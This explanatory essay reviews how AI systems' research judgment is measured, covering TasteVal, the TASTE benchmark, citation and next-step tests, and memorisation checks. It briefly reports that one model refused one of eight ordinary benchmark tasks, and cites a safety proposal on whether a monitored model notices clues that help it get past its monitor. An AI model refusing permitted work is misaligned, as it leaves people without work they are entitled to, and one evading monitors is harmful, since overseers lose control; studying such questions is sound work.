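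Air Street Press describes a research example of this problem in *AI needs science's search history* (2026). A laboratory without the right microscope will never choose an experiment that requires one. A model trained on the laboratory's records may learn to rate such experiments as rarely worthwhile, even though the laboratory ruled them out because of its budget, not their scientific merit.

Stated formally, let x be what the record contains about a proposal, y the outcome, and c = 1 if the laboratory ran the experiment. The records can teach a model

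E[y | x, c = 1],

but a judge of new proposals needs E[y | x]. The two are equal if the laboratory's choices depend on nothing outside the record that also helps predict the outcome. Experienced researchers often do know such things, so the better their unrecorded judgment is, the more misleading the record can be.

Suppose 100 proposals look alike on paper and 40 of them would work. A senior researcher knows that 50 rely on a faulty instrument, so she runs only the other 50. Of these, 30 work, and the record shows a 60% success rate. Only 10 of the rejected proposals would have worked. A model trained on the record will predict a 60% success rate for similar proposals, even in a laboratory where nobody knows about the instrument. More records of the same kind won't correct this error, because they don't include outcomes for rejected proposals. Since any number of the rejected 50 might have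 worked, the record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 80%.

Running some rejected experiments would narrow this range. If the laboratory picked 10 of the 50 at random, about two would work, giving an estimate of 20% for the rejected half and 40% overall. Air Street Press suggests that funders set aside part of a grant for this, and that researchers record the options, their expectations and reasons before the result arrives. Otherwise hindsight will also influence the record.

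Kanke avoided the problem by attempting every experiment that the agents proposed, including those they ranked last. The agents' own thresholds were passed by 47% of first choices, 29% of last choices and 37% of all experiments. Running only the first choices would have overestimated the overall pass rate by ten percentage points.

Selection can also bias the trained judges, because conference papers mostly contain ideas that somebody chose to test and then publish. Foster and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their development data, where they labelled each program by the best result eventually developed from it. The search had spent more effort on programs with good early scores, which gave those programs more chances to lead to something better.

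### Does a model need to choose its own experiments?

One explanation for models' weak research taste, proposed in May 2026, is that they have little control over what they learn from. On this view, a reward strengthens the parts of a network that helped produce the successful attempt, so a model should learn to make a kind of decision mainly by making such decisions and seeing what follows. For most of its training, however, a language model predicts text that people wrote, and its predictions have no effect on what it reads next.

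Reinforcement learning comes later and gives the model more control. The argument continues that it works well in mathematics and programming because a model can check many of its own intermediate steps. But it mostly sharpens abilities from the earlier phase, so it can't fully make up for the missing experience. On this view, developers should start letting models choose what to explore as early in training as possible.

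The argument includes an analogy with a classic experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. As one kitten walked around, it pulled the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. Likewise, a student who only carries out other people's projects may never learn which projects are worth starting.

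If this argument were strictly true, models would learn little from other people's finished experiments. The results above count against that. GPT-4.1 went from roughly chance to 77% accuracy on later ideas after training on 6,000 labelled pairs, without choosing or running any experiments.

Letting a model reason more freely didn't improve its accuracy on this task either. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on reasoning it had written itself, keeping only examples that ended in the right answer, and its accuracy stayed at about 48%. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to let a model find its own lines of reasoning. It reached about 71%, compared with 77.1% for training on the labels alone, though its predictions were easier to interpret.

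Other results fit the argument better. In the study of code histories, training the model by imitation stopped improving its proposals after three passes through the data, but rewarding its own attempts raised the score further. The preference models also chose better when they could run pilot experiments. But their parameters were fixed, so this shows that control over experiments helps when making a decision and doesn't establish that training requires it.

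None of these studies repeats the comparison that made the kitten experiment informative. In an equivalent test, two copies of a model would see the same experiments and results, but one would choose the experiments and the other would only read about them. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model benefits from choosing the experiments or from having better information.

The argument is stronger for the kind of taste that leads to breakthroughs, which may require disagreeing with almost everyone. Einstein kept both Maxwell's equations and the principle of relativity by giving up universal time, which most physicists took for granted. Rewarding a model for predicting citations or matching researchers' next steps does little to encourage such a choice. If the model favours a good idea that the field ignores for ten years, that judgment will be scored as a mistake in training.

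## How well do models choose and interpret experiments?

Most of the judges in the previous section gave a single verdict on someone else's written idea. A researcher working on a problem makes a series of decisions, seeing the result of each experiment before choosing the next. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, measures this kind of judgment. It covers what *TastyBench* calls tactical taste, because the problem is fixed and the model decides only how to work on it.

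### Eight tasks and a limited budget

The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them secret so that future models can't train on them. They did publish the instructions for a task they decided not to use. In it, the Researcher (the model under test) gets about 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the small model's average prediction error on good-quality text, with every language weighted equally. Mandarin has 1.47 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share without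 filtering, as a baseline for later experiments.

The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments one at a time. After each one, the Researcher reads a report with a score on validation data and decides what to do next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The Researcher chooses a submission, and the final result is that submission's score on test data the Researcher never sees.

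Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task. Each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the subject beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, so it is harder to match than a typical expert's attempt. The models made six attempts at each task, and their results are averages of those attempts.

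### Taste as compute saved

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. For example, if a model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another would average to 1. Direct comparison works badly for models far from the expert's level, so Jaffe and Sherburn first compare these models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result to a multiplier relative to the expert.

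A second measure, the performance multiplier, does not account for the time taken. It scales the final score so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert's result gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
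| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 did best, and in the standard setup it is the only model whose whole interval lies above the expert's level. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives almost the same multiplier (2.25). The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a different choice of tasks could change the average a lot. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

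The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has doubled about every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in pace.

The compute multiplier can grow much faster than the performance multiplier because experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose the expert's score rises by 0.07 each time the hours double, so it is 0.93 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that ends at 0.93 took 40 hours to do what the expert did in 20, so its compute multiplier is 0.5. A better model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and ends at 1.07, so its compute multiplier is 2. Its final score is only 15% higher than the first model's, but its compute multiplier is four times as high. In the real results, the compute multiplier similarly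 grew 2.7-fold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, while the performance multiplier grew by 13%.

This also makes the apparent acceleration harder to interpret. Scores usually climb steeply early in an attempt and then flatten, so a gain of a few points corresponds to little time for a weak model but many hours for a strong one. Steady progress in scores could therefore look like accelerating progress when converted into hours. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with different references and different ways of finding the break, and the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months, but all of these variants still convert scores into hours. The trend is useful to a laboratory estimating how much compute a model would save, but it is weaker evidence that judgment began to improve faster.

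### Reading the results

TasteVal measures interpretation only through its effect on the score, but the transcripts show some differences in how humans and Claude Fable 5.1 interpreted results. In the strongest human attempts, researchers first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. If repeated runs typically differ by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 could easily be luck, and a researcher who builds on it may waste the next few experiments.

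Fable 5.1 also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, except because of bugs. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Fable 5.1, and asked far more questions about the Coder's progress. Yet Fable 5.1 had an estimated compute multiplier of 1.72, so on these tasks either its habits did little harm or its other strengths made up for them.

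Newer models make better use of long attempts. Older ones such as o1 often got a first solution working, then varied its settings and improved little. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts produced a better test score after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by asking models to forecast the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. They gave the models a description of each experiment, plus the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores. They then divided each forecast's error by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If scores had typically changed by 0.10 and the forecast was off by 0.04, for example, the scaled error was 0.4.

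Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because retraining the same model gives a slightly different score. The best models' errors are about halfway between these two figures. At the current rate of improvement, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030, which is much slower progress than the compute multiplier suggests. A model can evidently choose experiments efficiently but be mediocre at forecasting their exact scores, perhaps because choosing only requires knowing which option is best.

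### Is this taste or optimisation of a metric?

The machine-learning researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a metric rather than taste. After every scored experiment, the Researcher gets a number that closely tracks its final result. Deciding what to measure is one of the hardest judgments in much of real research, but TasteVal sets the metric in advance.

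Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They warn that their tasks are deliberately easy to score, and attribute most of the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization". They had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most submissions with a compute multiplier below 0.5 followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings, while most of those above it combined published methods in a new way. A few changed the structure of a borrowed method, but none contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts.

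The experts' submissions had no such inventions either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% adjusted a recipe and 8% changed a borrowed method. So the lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from the experts, and it may reflect the limits of what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing. It also means that TasteVal provides little evidence about research directions far from the existing literature.

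A metric also doesn't determine which experiment to run next. It measures how good the Researcher's last attempt was, but the budget allows only a few dozen more, and choosing them well requires estimating what the Researcher would learn from each. The older models had the same metric and mostly used it to adjust settings, with poor results. Choosing experiments under a fixed metric is therefore part of taste, although it doesn't include choosing the metric.

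Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the metric helps by hiding it in four of the tasks. The Researcher knew that its submissions would be scored but not how, and had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the metric. In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Inventing a good measure shows taste more clearly than following one, and the newer model seems to have done it better here.

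A good score also may not carry over to the problem researchers care about. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone (0%) and a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, designing every experiment themselves, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The project supports the objection's distinction between optimising a measure and knowing how far to trust it.

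Jaffe and Sherburn put their post-2025 trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how quickly AI could automate AI research. This raised the probability that better taste alone would make each successive doubling of research speed arrive sooner from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the measured parts. That assumption is doubtful because the best model in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed with experienced researchers' choices between safety proposals only 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

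### Choosing a better next step than the researcher

Anthropic also tested models on decisions from its own researchers' work, which had no predefined score. It selected 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

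Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. All models were tested on the same moments, so this is reasonable evidence of improvement, although the difference is only about 17 moments.

It doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because selecting someone's mistakes makes almost any competent rival look good. Suppose two researchers are equally good, and the quality of each one's choices varies independently from moment to moment. If someone picks only moments when the first researcher's choice was in the worst third of her range, the second will have chosen better about 83% of the time. If they pick only moments from her best third, that falls to about 17%.

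Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and gives a useful check in a footnote. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours suggestions written by a model. Combining the two results also gives a rough idea of what the 64% is worth. If a share q of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, the model would win

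0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the comparisons. To win half of them, q would have to be about 0.68, so more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours. At a more believable 20%, the model would win about 29%. Real decisions also include many that are neither mistakes nor especially strong, and neither sample covers those.

Another limitation is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew how the researcher's choice turned out, but had to guess how the alternative would have. An assistant like this could still help a researcher who is about to take a detour. But she wouldn't know at the time that it was a detour, so she would need some way to tell when to trust the model over herself.

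### Prior taste or learning during the task?

TasteVal is good evidence of generalisation in one respect, because its tasks were unpublished and Jaffe and Sherburn required that simply copying solutions to similar problems wouldn't earn a high score. But the subjects, such as fine-tuning, are familiar, so it tests new problems in a known field. The Researcher can also search the web and gets feedback throughout. When it chooses its tenth experiment, it has nine reports in its context, most of them about the same task. A high multiplier could therefore come from taste acquired in training, quick in-context learning, or both.

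Some of the results suggest how large each part is. The ranking of models would have been almost the same if everyone had stopped after 5 hours instead of 40. Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for every cut-off from 10 hours onwards. Its advantage therefore appears early, as expected if much of it came from training. But Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, so by 10 hours it had probably seen the results of about six, and a model that learns quickly can learn a lot from that many.

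Opus 5.0's multiplier also rose with more thinking, from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest, with the same parameters each time. Jaffe and Sherburn also made it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It then often recorded numerical predictions and stopping conditions before an experiment, and its efficiency rose by an estimated further 38%, though the interval includes no gain. The extra thinking covers both the task in general and the latest results, so these figures don't separate the two sources of skill either.

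A fairly simple change to TasteVal would help. In the new version, the Researcher would write its full list of experiments before seeing any results. The Coder would run them in order until the budget ran out, and the one with the best validation score would become the final submission. The Researcher could think for as long as it liked, but could not revise the plan. If S_fixed is the average final score in this version and S_adaptive is the score in the normal one, then

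gain from feedback = S_adaptive − S_fixed.

In a third set of attempts, experiments would be chosen at random from a list of plausible ones, to provide the comparison with blind search that Lenat's program AM needed. The difference between S_fixed and this random score would measure the taste the model had at the start. Experts would have to work under all the same conditions. If a model beat them with a fixed plan but not with feedback, its advantage would come from what it already knew, whereas a model that beat them only with feedback would be better at learning.

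The gain from feedback still depends partly on training, since a model needs prior knowledge to interpret a result. Pairs of tasks with opposite answers would reveal more. Suppose two versions of the multilingual task have the same instructions and data but different training scripts, which the Researcher can't read. Repeating the scarce Zulu text helps in one version but hurts in the other, where a hidden setting makes the model being trained memorise repeated text. As in the earlier example of a field with two possible futures, a Researcher that relies only on taste from training will be wrong in at least one version. A good learner should stop repeating the text once results show that it hurts.

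The number of experiments the model needs before doing so would measure its sample efficiency within the task. *Research is exploration* treats sample efficiency as a separate unknown from how far taste generalises, and asks whether it differs between learning in context and further training. At Opus 5.5's average cost, six fixed-plan attempts at each of eight tasks would come to about $13,500. Repeating the 24 human expert attempts would cost about $219,000.

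## How well do models judge which questions are worth pursuing?

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problem and the score. Testing whether a model can choose the problem is harder, because 40 hours of experiments rarely show whether a question was worth asking. Researchers have instead compared models' choices with human ones, using measures such as experts' ratings, citations, the papers a field went on to publish, and the next steps that authors recommended.

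### Agreement with experts

Baig and colleagues started the TASTE benchmark with 93 proposals that full-time AI safety researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated the proposals. Baig and colleagues kept 45 questions, including some of their own, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. One of the questions is whether a model working inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as delays, that would help it get past the monitor.

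Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, spending about six minutes on each. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. These first scores were a poor standard because when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another preferred the same one only 53% of the time.

The four researchers then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's revised preferences against those of the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Discussion alone didn't help (49% agreement), and keeping only judgments researchers were strongly confident in helped a little (59%). Doing both raised agreement to 68%, or about 80% when the two scores also differed by at least two points. Talking to a colleague may have taught researchers when to trust their own judgment.

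After all these filters and a limit of ten appearances per proposal, 92 pairs remained. The experts scored an estimated 77% on them. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the test depends heavily on their taste.

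The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, and most did no better than chance. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but its 60% is weak evidence of taste, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, at least one would have scored that high about half the time. Fable 5's improvement from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest is more encouraging, though the difference is only about 11 pairs.

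Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Researchers and models were both told not to judge how well a proposal answered its question. The models' explanations relied on this anyway 42% of the time for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the others. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. So part of the gap comes from a bias that developers could probably fix, rather than from a lack of knowledge about research.

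Showing the models how the researchers had rated other proposals didn't reliably help. It raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models often used these examples to work out which techniques each researcher liked, which is a crude form of in-context learning.

The selection of proposals also made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a grader built on the same model discarded three-quarters of them before an agent picked the final three. The final three were therefore proposals that a language model had already judged favourably. A model that cannot rank these might still be able to reject a bad proposal.

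Disagreement among experts also limits how well any judge could score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every expert judgment is right with probability q, and that errors are independent. Two judgments then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.77 gives q ≈ 0.87, so a judge with perfect taste would score only 87%. A model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

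### Agreement with what researchers do next

Citations were an early alternative to ratings because they don't require recruiting experts. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, which *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a retitled version of the same post, defines as

V(t) = dC/dt,

where C is the number of citations so far. In practice, V is the slope of a line fitted to a paper's citation counts. The test used 200 papers from early 2024. The measure favours methods that many people can reuse quickly. It also takes time to accumulate, so by the time a paper has a score, newer models may have read it in training.

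Zhong and colleagues gave agents access only to papers published by the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

A language model summarised each paper and proposal by its type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, another model compared these parts with those of the five most similar proposals. Rare matches counted for more. If a share p of human papers matched another human paper on a part, its weight was −log₂ p, so p = 1/4 gave a weight of 2 and p = 1/32 a weight of 5.

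Even human papers seldom match each other, scoring between 11% and 14% on this scale. The proposals scored about 2%, or 18% of the human level. They did somewhat better on the literature they cited, reaching 26% of the human level. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only slightly.

The table shows how the gap varies between parts of an idea. For each part, it gives the share of human papers on machine-learning systems that had a match when every agent started from an assigned topic.

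| Part of the idea | Match in other human papers | Match in Llama 4 Scout's proposals | Match in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Much of the drop from problems to approaches is unavoidable, because approaches are more specific and people also match each other less on them. For example, models made of many components called experts slow down when they have to keep fetching experts from memory. A human team trained the part that selects experts to favour recently used ones. An agent that identified the same problem left the model unchanged. It proposed predicting which experts the model would need and fetching them in advance, and a skilled engineer might have proposed either approach.

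Another result is relevant to the modular approach. In the area of automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered most of the tasks and methods that human researchers used, provided the agents had topics and could read each other's work. But the proposals covered only about half of the task and method combinations in the human papers. They did so despite containing more distinct combinations overall (3,441 compared with 2,871).

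*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* tests a narrower choice with 80 questions, each of which describes a project's goal and results and gives two possible next steps. The project's own authors recommended one, and the other comes from a similar paper. The 19 source papers date from December 2025 to February 2026.

Eight models answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders. They chose the authors' step both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the other step both times on 15.0% to 36.2%, and on the rest their answer changed with the order.

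The stable disagreements clustered on particular questions. On 24 of the 80, at least four models rejected the authors' step both times. The models often preferred to scale a method up or test it more widely, although the study didn't adjust for how often such options were available. Even without any taste, a model could match the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did, by always choosing the step whose text is more similar to the project description.

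### Better designs, but not clearly better questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, scored each proposal's question separately from its design, which matters because a proposal can ask a dull question and answer it well. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 15 times each, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models first read summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, one of Hall's former advisers.

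Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4 won only 9% of its comparisons on design. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Models from 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates comparable groups, and almost all of them beat Snyder's designs. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate as 93%.

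The results for questions were very different. According to 杨, no model from before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons, and only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of Snyder. No OpenAI model, including Astra, passed 50%.

However, the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Suppose that a model's question really is better in a share t of comparisons, and that a grader recognises the better question with probability q. The model's expected win rate is then

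tq + (1 − t)(1 − q).

If graders pick the better question only half the time (q = 0.5), the model will win 50% of comparisons, however often it asks the better question (t). If q = 0.6, a model that asks the better question 90% of the time will win only 58%. A score near 50% could therefore mean that the questions are equally good or that the graders can't tell which is better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human asked it. That would be hard to detect in a blinded test unless the graders could guess who wrote each question.

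When models choose their own questions, they tend to stay close to what they have just read. In Kanke's study, 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper the agent had read, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four larger models wrote the same check first, whether they worked alone or as a team. Of the 194 sound, valuable and new experiments, the AI judges rated only 73 as non-obvious extensions of the paper or new directions.

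The agents' rankings picked out the judges' favourite experiment more often than chance (38% against 20%), but not clearly more often than choosing the experiment written first, which the agents ranked highest 47% of the time. A model may therefore show some of its taste in the order in which it comes up with ideas, and ranking them afterwards may add little. However, 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. All the judges were language models, so the study doesn't show whether people would have chosen better.

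### What the yardsticks measure

These tests don't measure the same ability, and a model with good taste could do badly on any of them.

| Test | Yardstick | Main result | How good taste could score badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Experts' ratings | Best model 60%, experts about 77% | The model sees a merit that the experts missed |
| Zhong and colleagues | Papers from the next eight months | 18% of the human level on ideas | Nobody has yet tried the model's good idea |
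| *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* | Authors' recommended next steps | 45.0% to 67.5% agreement in both orders | The step from the other paper is better |
| Kanke | AI judges who saw the results | 38%, against 20% for random picks | The idea's value would appear only in a larger study |
| Hall and Myers | Blinded comparison with published papers | Better designs, mostly not better questions | The graders can't recognise a better question |

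According to the direction-choice study, citations reflect a laboratory's fame and a journal's prestige more than the quality of the research. Authors' recommendations avoid that problem, but a paper's closing suggestions aren't necessarily what its authors do next, since they may keep their best idea to themselves.

Expert ratings come closest of these measures to a judgment of value, but they are expensive and noisy. Later papers are plentiful, but they record which questions people chose, not whether they chose well. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as agreement with a community's choices. A model could score well on it by learning what is fashionable.

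### Bad taste or merely different taste?

When a model and an expert prefer different proposals, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may value different things. People disagree with each other for both reasons too. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and traced 32% of the disagreements to misread proposals, unclear writing or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In all these cases someone is wrong, even if we can't yet tell who. But 21% came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and in those cases neither side has to be wrong.

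The direction-choice study tested for this difference by asking models to predict the authors' choice. A model that could predict their choice but preferred another should then switch its answer. The researchers also tried three smaller changes to the wording. Under each of the four wordings, about two-thirds or more of the models' stable disagreements with the authors remained, and most of the rest became inconsistent answers rather than agreement. The models therefore seem mostly to have misjudged what the authors would choose.

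People outside the project had trouble with this too. In a small pilot, ten participants answered some of 23 questions and chose the authors' step 61% of the time. They saw each question in only one order, so a rough comparison counts half of each model's inconsistent answers as agreement. The models then score between 54% and 76%. The best model may therefore have predicted the authors' choices better than these people did, although it answered more questions. People disagreed with the authors often enough that a model's disagreement with them isn't a good reason to call its taste bad.

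Blinded review is more informative because reviewers judge whether the unusual choices are good. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were AI proposals and half were papers from 2026, and half of each group had a close match in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success.

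Human papers without a match scored slightly higher for expected success than those with one (72 against 69), so reviewers didn't simply mark down unusual ideas. Unmatched AI proposals, however, scored lower than matched ones (47 against 54). This is evidence that when a model departs from what researchers are doing, it has more often found an idea weaker than theirs than a good one they overlooked. The overall ratings support this less, because AI proposals trailed human papers by 11 points whether or not they had a match.

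The comparison has two other weaknesses. Reviewers judged 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers to be AI-written, so they may have given lower scores to anything that looked machine-written. The human papers also leave out ideas that researchers abandoned, while the AI proposals include the models' bad ideas.

Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating (22.5). DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching them but received the highest rating of any model (46.9), close to the human papers' 49.5. Perhaps Llama's proposals were vague enough to fit the problems and motivations of many papers. Each model's rating is based on only 16 proposals, but the contrast is large enough to make agreement with human ideas a doubtful target for training.

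### When memory looks like judgment

A model that has read a paper can recommend its experiments without any judgment. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions in a test and has an accuracy of a on the others. Its score will be

m + (1 − m)a.

A model that remembers a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest, with a 50% chance of being right each time, would score 60%, the same as the best model on TASTE. Baig and colleagues avoided the problem of memorised answers by using newly written proposals whose ratings nobody had published. Tests that use published papers can rule out memorisation only if we know what each model was trained on.

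A dispute over a 2026 test shows how hard it is to establish whether models can judge which questions are worth pursuing. The researchers took four AI safety papers, hid everything except the main finding, and had seven models predict the missing experiments. To check for memorised papers, they showed each model the shortened text and asked whether it recognised the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for one paper, so the researchers excluded those results from their totals.

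A reader pointed out that this couldn't be right, because Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. It was also suspicious that two weaker models recalled a paper that the stronger Claude Fable 5 didn't. The researchers accepted the criticism and tried another check, giving the models only a paper's title and asking who wrote it. None of the models could name any of the disputed paper's authors.

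The new check was also flawed. Three models named four of another paper's five authors, but they could have guessed the names from a well-known paper on a related topic that much the same team had written in February 2025. The reader suggested asking instead for as many details of the paper's contents as possible, and comparing the answers with guesses from a model trained before the paper came out.

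But knowing the team didn't help the models predict its experiments. That paper was the hardest of the four. Even with 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered only two of its seven hidden findings, compared with all eight for the easiest paper. The five they missed concerned a training technique that no model connected with the main finding. Even after the researchers revealed one result about that technique, the models found few of the others.

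Memory doesn't seem to explain the results of Zhong and colleagues either. The two models that finished training before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14%. If the newer models were copying, one would expect them to score higher than the older ones. However, the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't rule out an effect of exposure.

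A model could more easily score well on the political-science test by reconstructing someone else's published natural experiment, because the graders judged each study as if nobody knew its answer. Doing so would show that the model knows good designs, which is useful to a researcher, but not that it could invent one.

### Do models do better where answers can be checked?

The case for proxy skills suggests that models should be better at judgments that someone can check, because developers can train on those. The contrast between judging designs and judging questions in political science fits this. A model can learn the accepted reasons for calling a comparison misleading from textbooks and referees' reports, but there is no such list for what makes a question important. TasteVal also fits, since the best models beat the experts when they had a score to guide them.

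Other results fit less well. Forecasting whether an experiment will pass a fixed threshold is as easy to check as any research judgment, yet the agents in Kanke's study were only moderately good at it. Their average squared error, with outcomes coded as 1 or 0, was 0.192, compared with 0.240 when every experiment was given the average pass rate from the other papers. Fresh copies of the same models forecast about as well after seeing only the paper and the proposed experiments, so the agents' reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage. The older models that Ho and colleagues tested were poor at recognising unsound designs.

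A rival explanation is that models do well at whatever is already common in the literature. Zampa studies whether agents do better when they follow well-represented approaches, using the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, in which agents write economic policy papers that compete with human ones. Political economists have published many natural experiments, so this explanation also predicts better designs. Unlike the proxy explanation, it predicts poor designs in a field with little literature, even if they are easy to check.

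The findings of Zhong and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this idea. Agents matched human ideas best in automated research, the newest and smallest of the four areas, and worst in the large, established ones. But a small field offers fewer directions to choose from, which makes a match more likely even without better judgment.

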